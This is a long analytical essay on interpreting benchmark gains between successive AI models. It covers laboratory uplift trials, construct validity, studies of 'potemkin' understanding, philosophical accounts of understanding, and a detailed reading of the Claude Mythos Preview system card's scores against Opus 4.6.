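Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for biological research. It had noticed that Opus 5 tended to build elaborate checks on its own work and then spend hours repairing them, sometimes until it ran out of time. The clearest example came from a small trial in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a protein-design project. It had to deliver 30 designs for proteins that bind to GDF-8, a muscle-regulating protein, but not to the very similar GDF-11.

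| Evidence | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Anthropic's own capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| RNA task with 24 hours and eight graded earlier attempts to learn from | Slightly lower on all measures but one | Slightly higher on all measures but one |
| Protein-design project | 17 unranked designs in one run, none in the other | 30 ranked designs in its only run |

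The longer version of the RNA task and the protein trial both suggest that Opus 5 does worse when a project is long and the model has to decide for itself when the work is good enough. Their agreement makes the judgement more plausible.

But the protein trial consisted of only three runs. If the two models were equally able and one of the three runs happened to succeed, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. Anthropic also used an early version of Opus 5, and it reported whether the designs arrived but not how well they bound to GDF-8. Because Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, it limited its biology testing of Opus 5 to automated tests and ran no trials with people, which might have shown otherwise.

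Anthropic was right that equal scores on short tests don't establish that two models are equally good at research. But for a safety decision, underestimating a model is the more serious error, because the company may leave out precautions. It should therefore require more evidence to discount a high score than a low one.

### Help for people in a laboratory

A model's own score also differs from the help it gives to a person. That help, often called uplift, is a difference between two groups of people:

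uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A model could answer every benchmark question correctly and still not improve people's scientific work, if they could find the same answers on the web or if their experiments failed for other reasons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that benchmarks leave out the hands-on skill a laboratory procedure requires. Benchmarks also don't show whether a beginner can get expert-level answers out of a model.

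The study was a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on one task, growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

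With about 76 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in core-task completion rates runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. That rules out a large benefit, but the models could still double a success rate that starts near 6%. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

A gain in a model's score may lead to a smaller gain in laboratory work. Suppose, for example, that a novice asks the right question half of the time and carries out a correct instruction successfully 30% of the time. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, the novice succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12% of cases. With a successor that answers 90% correctly, the novice succeeds in 13.5%. The model's 10-point gain raises the novice's success rate by only 1.5 points, and a trial would need about 7,700 people in each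 group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Experienced scientists may benefit more than novices, since they ask better questions and make fewer manual errors. A trial to measure how much an upgrade helps them would have to give one group the predecessor and another the successor. The novice trial compared AI with no AI, so it didn't measure the effect of upgrading.

### New results as evidence

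Some models have done work that no exam tests. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

A solved open problem is better evidence than an exam score because nobody had the answer, so the model can't have memorised it, and because the result has value in itself. One confirmed case also refutes the claim that models can only repeat what people already know. But Fable 5.2 solved its physics problems in the same month that it failed to meet the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's tasks, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The results may differ because a solution in theoretical physics or mathematics can be checked step by step, whereas a good research plan depends on judgement.

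Announcements of solved open problems don't show how often a model succeeds, because companies seldom list the problems they tried without success. Suppose a predecessor and its successor each have a 1% chance of solving a typical open problem. If people try the predecessor on 20 problems, the chance of at least one success is 18%. If they try the successor on 500, the chance is over 99%. The successor will probably look better only because people tried it on more problems.

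People also choose which problems to give the model. A mathematician who knows what models are good at will pick questions that suit them, and may supply the idea that makes the solution possible. Fields where a computer or a referee can check an answer quickly will produce more announced successes than fields where a test takes six months in a laboratory. A run of results in mathematics and theoretical physics is therefore weak evidence that the new model would help a cell biologist.

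For each announced result, a reader should look for the number of problems tried, the attempts and money spent on each, how much people contributed, and whether anyone tested the predecessor under the same conditions. That last comparison is often easy to run, since the older model usually remains available for months after a launch. A company could list open problems before testing, give both models the same budget for each, and publish the failures along with the successes. If the successor solved six of 100 problems and the predecessor none, an exact paired test would give p = 0.03, which would be direct evidence that the successor is better at producing new results.

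## Judging what the gain shows about understanding

OpenAI's 2024 claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" was about accuracy on one set of science questions. People often shorten such claims to "PhD-level", which sounds like a statement about how much the model understands. Reading it that way relies on an argument that people rarely write out:

1. People who score this high on the test understand the subject.
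2. The model scores this high.
3. So the model understands the subject.

The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, which is that the test works for models as it does for people.

Even for people, the evidence is incomplete. GPQA's experts answered questions only in their own fields, so there is no record of anyone scoring 96% across physics, chemistry and biology, and HLE has no human scores. Still, a person who scored that well on either benchmark would surely understand a great deal, because learning the subject would be easier than memorising answers to thousands of possible questions.

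That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which can store far more text than any student. Abilities that usually occur together in people also may not in a model. A physicist who can work out the energy levels of an atom can also count the coffee mugs in a picture, but Humanity's First Exam found that leading models failed at tasks that simple.

### Construct validity

The missing premise is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and understanding is another of these.

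Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They used a keyword search and an AI model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
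|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures that quality | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested qualities, which have several possible definitions or no clear one. Almost every paper had at least one weakness. These counts involve judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review doesn't cover HLE, which came out later. A benchmark can be good without a stated justification, but readers then have to work out for themselves what a higher score means.

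Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, as an example. Its makers said the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A new model that scores five points higher than its predecessor may therefore be better at reasoning, or only better at understanding the questions.

Comparing gains across several tests can help to separate such explanations. If a model has improved at physics, its scores should rise on other physics tests too (convergent validity), and they should rise less on tests of unrelated subjects (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to language models. Here are invented gains for two successors that look identical on a multiple-choice physics exam:

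| Test | Gain of successor A | Gain of successor B |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, multiple choice | 8 points | 8 points |
| Physics, written answers | 7 points | 1 point |
| Law, multiple choice | 1 point | 7 points |
| Law, written answers | 0 points | 1 point |

Successor A got better at physics, while successor B got better at multiple-choice exams. A launch table with only the first row couldn't show this difference. A's results still don't establish that it understands physics, because a company could get the same results by training the model on thousands of physics questions in both formats.

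A test's validity can also change between two launches. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a score as the model's real quality plus a systematic bias plus noise. For a predecessor (1) and a successor (2), that gives

observed gain = (real quality₂ − real quality₁) + (bias₂ − bias₁) + noise

As with contamination, a bias that both models share cancels out, but extra training of the successor for the test's format would look like progress. In Esposito and Zhang's mathematical model, an item best separates the leading AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability, so as models improve, any further gain depends on fewer and harder items. They derived this from assumed equations and did not measure it, but it fits what has happened to GPQA Diamond. If most of the questions that a predecessor still misses are about obscure facts, its successor's gain will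 mostly be in obscure facts, whatever the benchmark is called.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concepts.

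The formal version starts with X, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone S is a minimal set of strings such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

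A person who answers every question in the keystone set correctly understands the whole concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all of those questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept still differs from the correct one. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to impress visitors.

For example, suppose there are three yes-or-no questions about a concept, and everyone who misunderstands it gets the first one wrong. That question alone is then a keystone for people. If a model gets the first question right and the third wrong, which no person does, the first question alone can't test the model's understanding. A keystone is certain to work for models only if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

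Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Example | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
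|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first rate, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that 1 would mean "no better than chance", since guessing gets half of the classification questions right.

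In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions were, researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate request, judge whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means a model's judgements always agreed with its earlier answers and 1 means they agreed no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

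Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions on a concept, answer them, and grade the answers. One model asked how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. Models disagreed with their own answers about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, and the grader misses some wrong answers. But a model that understands a concept can still make a slip, so the figure is a lower bound on errors more than on misunderstanding.

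DeepSeek's two models show how hard it is to summarise a change from one model to the next. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, made fewer mistakes than DeepSeek-V3 in classifying examples and contradicted itself less about its own examples. But it made more mistakes in editing (52% compared with 36%) and disagreed more often with its own answers to new questions. A reader could use these results to argue either that R1 understood the concepts better than V3 or that it understood them worse.

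### Objections to the study

The study's most serious gap is its lack of a human baseline, which the LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people who know what a Shakespearean sonnet is would struggle to write one in correct metre. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some failures are strange, but not how much more often models fail than people do.

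The post also halves all three rates to correct for doubling. That goes too far, because only the classification rate was doubled, and 40% of the generated and edited answers really were wrong. Some of the answer keys are also debatable. The test items for psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases each post showed.

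A definition is also a weak keystone. Few teachers would conclude from one correct definition that a student had mastered a concept, and GPQA questions require applying concepts rather than defining them, which the models in the study did poorly. The researchers also simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got all ten further questions right. A model that is right 93% of the time would pass less than half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

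The study is therefore good evidence that a correct definition from a model of that period was a poor guide to whether the model could use the concept. It is much weaker evidence about exams that test application, and it included no concepts from physics, chemistry or biology.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of this benchmark on later models. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, use a concept consistently. Each model produced something with a stated property, then judged in a separate request whether its output had that property. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, such as being clearly marked, and later denied that the line had all of them.

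The models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example of their own and 0.60 when they judged a list of examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models therefore still contradict themselves, but these figures can't show how much they have improved since 2025. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which was the most incoherent model in the earlier one but close to perfect on several of the new tests. The result evidently depends heavily on which concepts and prompts the testers choose.

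A model can also be consistently wrong, like a person who always writes haikus with 5-8-5 syllables instead of 5-7-5. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam. They compared only ten models, so some other difference between the models could explain this. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

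Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of understanding in *ConceptARC at Scale*. In each of their 1,600 puzzles, a model gets three pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to ten new grids. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

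The model would have got all ten grids right in about 63% of the puzzles if it either had each rule completely or lacked it completely, and in about 1% if each grid were an independent trial with the same chance of success. The real figure is between the two, which suggests that the model had some rules completely and others only partly. Some failures may also be copying errors, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

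Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, got only 10.5% of the grids right. The newer model did better on all sixteen concepts tested, with gains ranging from 29 points on counting to 71 points on completing shapes. The gain is in handling grids, not in science, but it is better evidence of improved understanding than a gain on a fixed list of exam questions would be, because the puzzles are new and require a model to infer a rule and reuse it.

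### Understanding as an ability

Whether any such result amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it using a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation fits the evidence and is free of contradictions. de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, restate his test for intelligibility, which is whether scientists "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of a theory without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who understands gases can see that a sealed can will swell when heated before calculating how much.

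Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turn this account into a proposal for testing both people and models. On their view, understanding comes in degrees, and three kinds of question measure it:

- What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation. Some involve a comparison, such as why one patient rather than another got better with the same treatment.
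- What-if questions ask how things would be different if something changed.

What-if questions are the most demanding, because they require a good explanation and the skill to use it. Barman and colleagues argue that teachers already judge students in this way, by what they can do and not by looking inside their heads, and that models deserve the same treatment. They proposed a benchmark along these lines. In November 2025, de Regt was still working on a common measure for people and machines, according to Middlebrooks' *Does AI understand what it produces?*

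The classic objection to this account is a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every possible input in an enormous table. It would pass any test of ability by looking up the answers, yet it seems to understand nothing.

A defender can reply that no such machine could exist, but this reply works only for open-ended questioning. With only 1,000 choices for each word, there are 10⁹⁰ possible strings of thirty words. Even if only one in a billion made sense, a table of replies would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so anything that handles new questions well must do more than look up answers. A table for GPQA Diamond, however, would need just 198 entries, one for each question.

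### Understanding as internal organisation

Block's machine suggests that how a system produces its answers matters as well as whether they are right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, develop this idea using research on the inner workings of neural networks. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and look for structures inside a model that make such connections at three levels:

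- Conceptual understanding links different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model announced that it was the bridge, so the pattern affects what the model writes.
- Understanding the state of the world links things through facts. A small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello learned to suggest legal moves, even in a quarter of the possible games that researchers had kept out of its training. From its internal activity, they could read whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.
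- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with one compact mechanism. Some networks memorise their training examples, show no progress for a long time, and then suddenly begin to answer new examples correctly. Their internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as if a rule had replaced a list.

Beckmann and Queloz add that a model can use a general mechanism for one task and memorised fragments for another. Readers therefore have to ask task by task whether a model understands.

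The best reply comes from the ability account. Barman and colleagues see no reason why understanding should require one particular mechanism when different mechanisms could produce the same skill. The internal account also depends partly on behaviour, because researchers recognise a useful structure by what it allows the model to do. It is hard to apply in practice too, since these experiments used a small Othello network and a Claude model from 2024, and launch tables report no such experiments for either the new model or the old one.

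A model's internal categories may also differ from the ones a test's makers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues had sorted their puzzles by concepts such as "inside and outside", but the models grouped them internally mainly by the operation required, such as moving or recolouring an object. These categories were general, and the models could solve many of the puzzles with them.

### The view that behaviour can't settle it

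John Searle denied that any performance could prove understanding. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes back perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols and has no access to what they mean.

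The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Defenders respond that there would then be two systems in one head, only one of which understands Chinese, and neither side has persuaded the other.

If Searle is right, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra both lack understanding, and no benchmark result is evidence otherwise. Finding a structure inside the model wouldn't be evidence either, since the structure would be more symbol manipulation. Searle's argument is no reason to doubt that the newer model is more capable, because that model would answer more questions correctly and be more useful to a chemist whether or not it understood chemistry.

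Landgrebe and Smith object for a different reason, which concerns what machines can do. A model learns from past data, and good test results guarantee good future results only if the future resembles that data. They argue that human thought and its surroundings keep producing situations that past data don't cover, so no model can match general human intelligence. An exam score does not guarantee good results on other kinds of questions, but that doesn't prove the model will fail on them, and people have no guarantee in new situations either. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs implies failures that testers can look for.

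### Three ways to get one mark

A gain between two generations raises a narrower question, which is what changed in the way the model gets its answers. An elementary physics item shows why the mark alone can't answer it:

> A 0.5 kg block on a frictionless table is attached to a wall by a spring with a stiffness of 50 N/m. How long does one full oscillation take? (A) 0.06 s (B) 0.10 s (C) 0.63 s (D) 6.3 s

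A multiple-choice question might ask how long a 0.5 kg block on a spring of stiffness 50 N/m takes to complete one oscillation. The answer is C, 0.63 seconds, from T = 2π√(m/k) = 2π√(0.5/50), where m is the mass and k is the stiffness. A model that chooses C earns one point whether it has seen this question and its answer, has learned to put the two numbers into this formula, or understands how the spring's pull and the block's mass together determine the motion.

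Barman and colleagues use a block on a spring to illustrate what-if questions, asking what would happen if the stiffness changed or the spring broke. The table extends their idea and shows the answer that each route would lead to:

| Follow-up question | Recalled answer | Learned formula | Grasp of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the block weighs 2 kg? | 0.63 s (wrong) | 1.26 s (right) | 1.26 s (right) |
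| What if you cut the spring in half and attach the block to one of the halves? | 0.63 s (wrong) | 0.63 s (wrong) | 0.44 s (right), because half a spring is twice as stiff |
| If the spring gets stiffer the further it is stretched or squeezed, does a longer pull change the time? | No answer stored | No (wrong), because the formula doesn't include the distance | Yes, it gets shorter (right) |
| What if the spring breaks as the block passes the midpoint? | 0.63 s (wrong) | 0.63 s (wrong) | The block slides on at a constant speed (right) |

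The question about the stiffening spring can be answered without calculation, as de Regt's test for intelligibility requires. It also helps to ask why pulling the block twice as far on the original spring doesn't change the time. Someone who grasps the principle can explain that the force is then twice as large, so the block moves twice as fast and covers twice the distance in the same time.

No single follow-up is decisive. Cutting a spring in half is a common textbook exercise, so a model may have memorised that answer too, or learned a separate rule for it. Testers therefore need several new follow-ups for each item. They should ask each one more than once, in separate conversations, so that they don't mistake a slip for a lack of understanding. A model that has learned enough rules to get every new follow-up right does understand according to the ability account, but under the internal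 account that still depends on whether it has one compact mechanism or a long list of rules.

### Follow-up questions for both generations

Follow-up questions are most useful on items that only the successor got right. The predecessor should get the same questions, because it may have missed the original item through an arithmetic slip. On an item about a spring, for example, if the predecessor correctly explains how the spring works and what happens when it breaks, the successor's extra point reflects more careful calculation, not new understanding of springs.

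Suppose testers do this for 100 physics items and get these results:

| Items answered correctly | Predecessor | Successor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Same items with new numbers | 69 | 84 | 15 |
| Changed set-ups, such as the half spring | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| What-if questions without calculation | 35 | 36 | 1 |

A launch table would show only the first row. The gain remains when the numbers in the problems change, so it didn't come from recalled answers. It almost disappears when the set-up changes, which suggests that the successor has learned more formulas or applies them more accurately, but doesn't better understand when they hold.

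The gap in accuracy between two kinds of question can be misleading without the two accuracies themselves. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines such a gap for questions about other people's minds as the accuracy on identifying what someone believes or feels, minus the accuracy on using that to predict what they will do. The paper reports both accuracies because a gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both tasks or bad at both. In the physics example, the successor did better on both the original items and the changed set-ups, but the gap between them grew from 30 points to 42, so the gap alone would make the better model look worse.

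### Claims a gain can support

Statements about a successor can be ranked by how much evidence they need. Each claim in this table needs its own evidence and the evidence for all the claims above it:

| Claim about the successor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It answers more items like these | A gain larger than chance, with both models run under the same conditions |
| It has learned more of the subject's facts and methods | Gains on items it can't have seen, and on tests of the same subject in other formats |
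| It can use more of the subject's concepts in unfamiliar cases | Gains on changed set-ups, over repeated attempts |
| It understands more of the phenomena tested | Better explanations and better answers to what-if questions, checked by experts |
| It understands the field | The same across the whole field, along with a grasp of how its topics fit together and where its theories stop working |

A launch table based on well-run tests can support the claim about similar items. The claim about facts and methods also needs evidence against contamination, which some companies publish. To support broader claims about understanding, testers need questions of a kind not found in exams such as GPQA. Universities similarly require more than a multiple-choice score for a doctorate, which they award for original research that candidates often have to defend against follow-up questions.

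The fourth claim is comparative, so it can be true of a model that understands very little. On the ability account, a successor that correctly answers 30 of 100 what-if questions has improved a great deal on a predecessor that answered 10, though it still fails most of them. Someone who holds the internal account would want to see what had changed inside the model before accepting the claim, and Searle would reject it because he would deny that either model understands anything.

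An exam score gives the least support to the claim that a model understands a whole field. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes being able to do something from "objectual" understanding, which means grasping enough of the connections that unify a domain. A model that solves an open problem in physics may have shown great ability in one area without showing that it grasps how the rest of the field fits together.

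Fields also differ in what they count as understanding. De Regt and colleagues compared nine disciplines and noted that testing whether someone can see consequences without calculating mainly suits fields with mathematical theories. Theoretical physicists usually want a derivation to also have a physical interpretation, while astrophysicists may try to trace an observed signal back through a chain of causes, often using a simulation. A claim that a successor "understands more science" would therefore need separate evidence from each science, based on questions that researchers in that science accept as a fair test.

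## One launch read from start to finish

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its abstract describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Newer models have since replaced both. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos has reached version 5.2. But the April comparison is still useful for practice, because the system cards for both models describe the tests in detail.

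| Test | Opus 4.6 (predecessor) | Mythos Preview (successor) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 64.7% | 11.6 |
| USAMO 2026 | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 |
| LAB-Bench FigQA, without tools | 58.5% | 79.7% | 21.2 |

Anthropic's standard settings for Mythos Preview were max effort, default sampling and "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think about each question. Anthropic averaged five runs unless it stated otherwise. Its February card lists the same standard settings for Opus 4.6, and both cards normally report results for the final version of each model.

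### GPQA Diamond: a small gain near the ceiling

Both models answered the same 198 questions under the same settings. The unrounded scores are 91.31% and 94.55%, or 904 and 936 correct answers out of 990 over five runs. The new model therefore got about six more questions right per run on average.

If we treat the two results as separate scores from single runs, the gain is 1.3 standard errors. That is too low, because both models answered the same questions five times. Pairing the items might lower the standard error to about 1.8 points. If half of the remaining variance is answer noise, averaging five runs would lower the standard error to 1.4 points, and the gain would be 2.3 standard errors. Without item-level results, a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

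Opus 4.6 missed about 17 of the 198 questions per run, and Mythos Preview missed about 11. Expert reviewers have called seven of the questions unreliable. If both models missed all seven, Opus 4.6 missed about ten of the remaining 191 and Mythos Preview about four, which would be a large improvement on the questions that can still reveal a difference between the models.

But six memorised answers would produce the same gain. Anthropic filtered its training data for test questions as usual, but the three leak investigations in the April card covered other benchmarks. The new model is probably a little better at questions like these, and this row alone doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

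### Humanity's Last Exam: a large gain of uncertain size

Both cards describe the 2,500-question version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). If Anthropic used every question, the score rose by about 12 standard errors without tools and 8 with tools, so chance can't explain either gain.

Anthropic graded HLE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its February tests and with Claude Opus 4.6 in April. The April card refers readers to the February one for how Anthropic tested older Claude models, and it doesn't mention regrading their HLE answers, so the predecessor's score probably comes from Sonnet 4.5.

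The change of grader could well account for a point or two of the 16.8-point gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Without tools, Opus 4.6 got 60% of the questions wrong, according to its grader. For the change of grader to explain the whole gain, 28% of the answers marked wrong would have to be right (16.8 / 60), which is hard to believe when most answers are a letter, a number or a short phrase.

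The answer key is a bigger worry, since later corrections changed the question or answer in about 26% of the text items. Opus 4.6 matched the original key on 20% of those. If the two models scored the same on the other items, Mythos Preview would have had to match the original key on about 85% of the changed ones to lead by 16.8 points. The faulty key could plausibly have added a few points to the gap or hidden a few, but it could not plausibly account for all 16.8.

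Leaked answers are also unlikely to explain the whole gain. If Mythos Preview were otherwise no better than Opus 4.6, it would have had to memorise the answers to 28% of the exam to get its score. Memorising 5% would have added only about 3 points. Mythos Preview probably did have more opportunity to see the questions, though, because Opus 4.6's web data ended in May 2025.

For the runs with tools, Anthropic gave both models web search, page fetching and code execution, with a limit of three million tokens, and applied its usual blocklist and transcript checks. Tools added 13.1 points to Opus 4.6's score but only 7.9 to Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview had missed fewer questions without tools, so it had less room to improve. The gains were equal to 22% of the questions Opus 4.6 had missed without tools and 18% of those Mythos Preview had missed. These shares are so similar that they don't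 support the idea that the older model gained more because it could look up much of what the newer one already knew.

Mythos Preview is clearly better than Opus 4.6 at closed academic questions, though the size of the gap is uncertain by several points. It is less clear how much of the improvement is in science. Mathematics makes up so much of the exam that a 41-point gain in that subject alone would produce the whole 16.8-point improvement. A gain confined to mathematics is unlikely, but the USAMO scores show that a very large gain there is possible.

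### USAMO 2026: new questions, but only six

Anthropic says the March exam took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Leaked solutions are therefore not a concern. The model had no tools, ran at max effort and attempted each of the six problems ten times.

Grading proofs is harder than checking a short answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof, and then Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview judged it. Mythos Preview, the new model, therefore helped grade its own proofs, which looks like a serious flaw.

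But each proof received the lowest of the three marks, so a lenient Anthropic model couldn't raise a proof above Gemini's mark. Gemini found no problem with 58 of the 60 proofs. The Anthropic judges could still have inflated the gain by marking Opus 4.6 too harshly. MathArena, which runs its own evaluations of the same exam, gave Opus 4.6 47.0%, compared with Anthropic's 42.3%. Using MathArena's figure for the older model reduces the gain from 55.3 points to 50.6. Gemini may also have repaired small gaps in the proofs when it rewrote them, and none of the judges would have seen those gaps.

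Six problems are a small sample, but the scores limit how much luck could have helped the new model. To average 97.6% overall, it must have averaged at least 85% on every problem. Its gains total about 332 percentage points, and no problem can contribute more than 100, so it must have improved on at least four of the six. A different exam might still have produced a noticeably different gain. If gains vary between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average gain over six problems has a standard error of about 16 points.

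This row is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at olympiad proofs, but not that it is better at science.

### FigQA: a predecessor tested again

Anthropic changed its image tests between February and April in three ways. Models could now use Python image-analysis libraries as well as a cropping tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, because the older model sometimes returned badly formatted grades, which lowered scores. The grader also received the tested model's thinking, which Anthropic had previously removed.

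Anthropic then re-evaluated "all prior models" with the new tools and grader, and it gives new FigQA scores for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older scores are still in the February card, so a reader can see how much the rerun mattered. CharXiv, the test of charts from scientific papers, went through the same change:

| Test | Opus 4.6 in February | Opus 4.6 in April | Mythos Preview | Gain over February score | Gain over April score |
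|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA, without tools | 58.0% | 58.5% | 79.7% | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| FigQA, with tools | 78.3% | 75.1% | 89.0% | 10.7 | 13.9 |
| CharXiv, without tools | 68.5% | 61.5% | 86.1% | 17.6 | 24.6 |
| CharXiv, with tools | 77.4% | 78.9% | 93.2% | 15.8 | 14.3 |

The rerun barely changed the FigQA result without tools. Anthropic had announced in February that Opus 4.6 with tools surpassed human experts, who scored 77%. In the April rerun, the same model had more tools but scored 75.1%, below the experts.

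Opus 4.6 scored seven points lower on CharXiv without tools when it was run under the same conditions as the new model. Anthropic found that letting the grader see the thinking hardly affected scores, except that it noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score on this test. Matching the conditions therefore increased the new model's gain from 17.6 points to 24.6, and it isn't obvious that the larger figure is fairer.

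The size of a gain also depends on which predecessor we choose. Without tools, Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FigQA (59.3%) and much higher on CharXiv (73.1%), so Mythos Preview's CharXiv gain over Sonnet 4.6 is smaller, at 13.0 points.

The April card doesn't give the number of FigQA questions. Even with only 100 questions, a gain of 21.2 points would be 3.3 standard errors if we treat the results as separate scores from single runs. Anthropic's chart also shows 95% intervals.

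The risk of leaks is harder to judge. FigQA's figures come from published biology papers, which a web crawler may well collect. Anthropic removes training images whose perceptual hash matches that of a test image. A perceptual hash is a short code that usually stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Anthropic tested CharXiv with rewritten questions but reports no such test for FigQA. Mythos Preview would have had to memorise about half of the test for leaks alone to explain the gain.

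FigQA is the benchmark here most directly related to a scientist's work, and its results support the claim that Mythos Preview reads biology figures much better than Opus 4.6.

### If one fact changed

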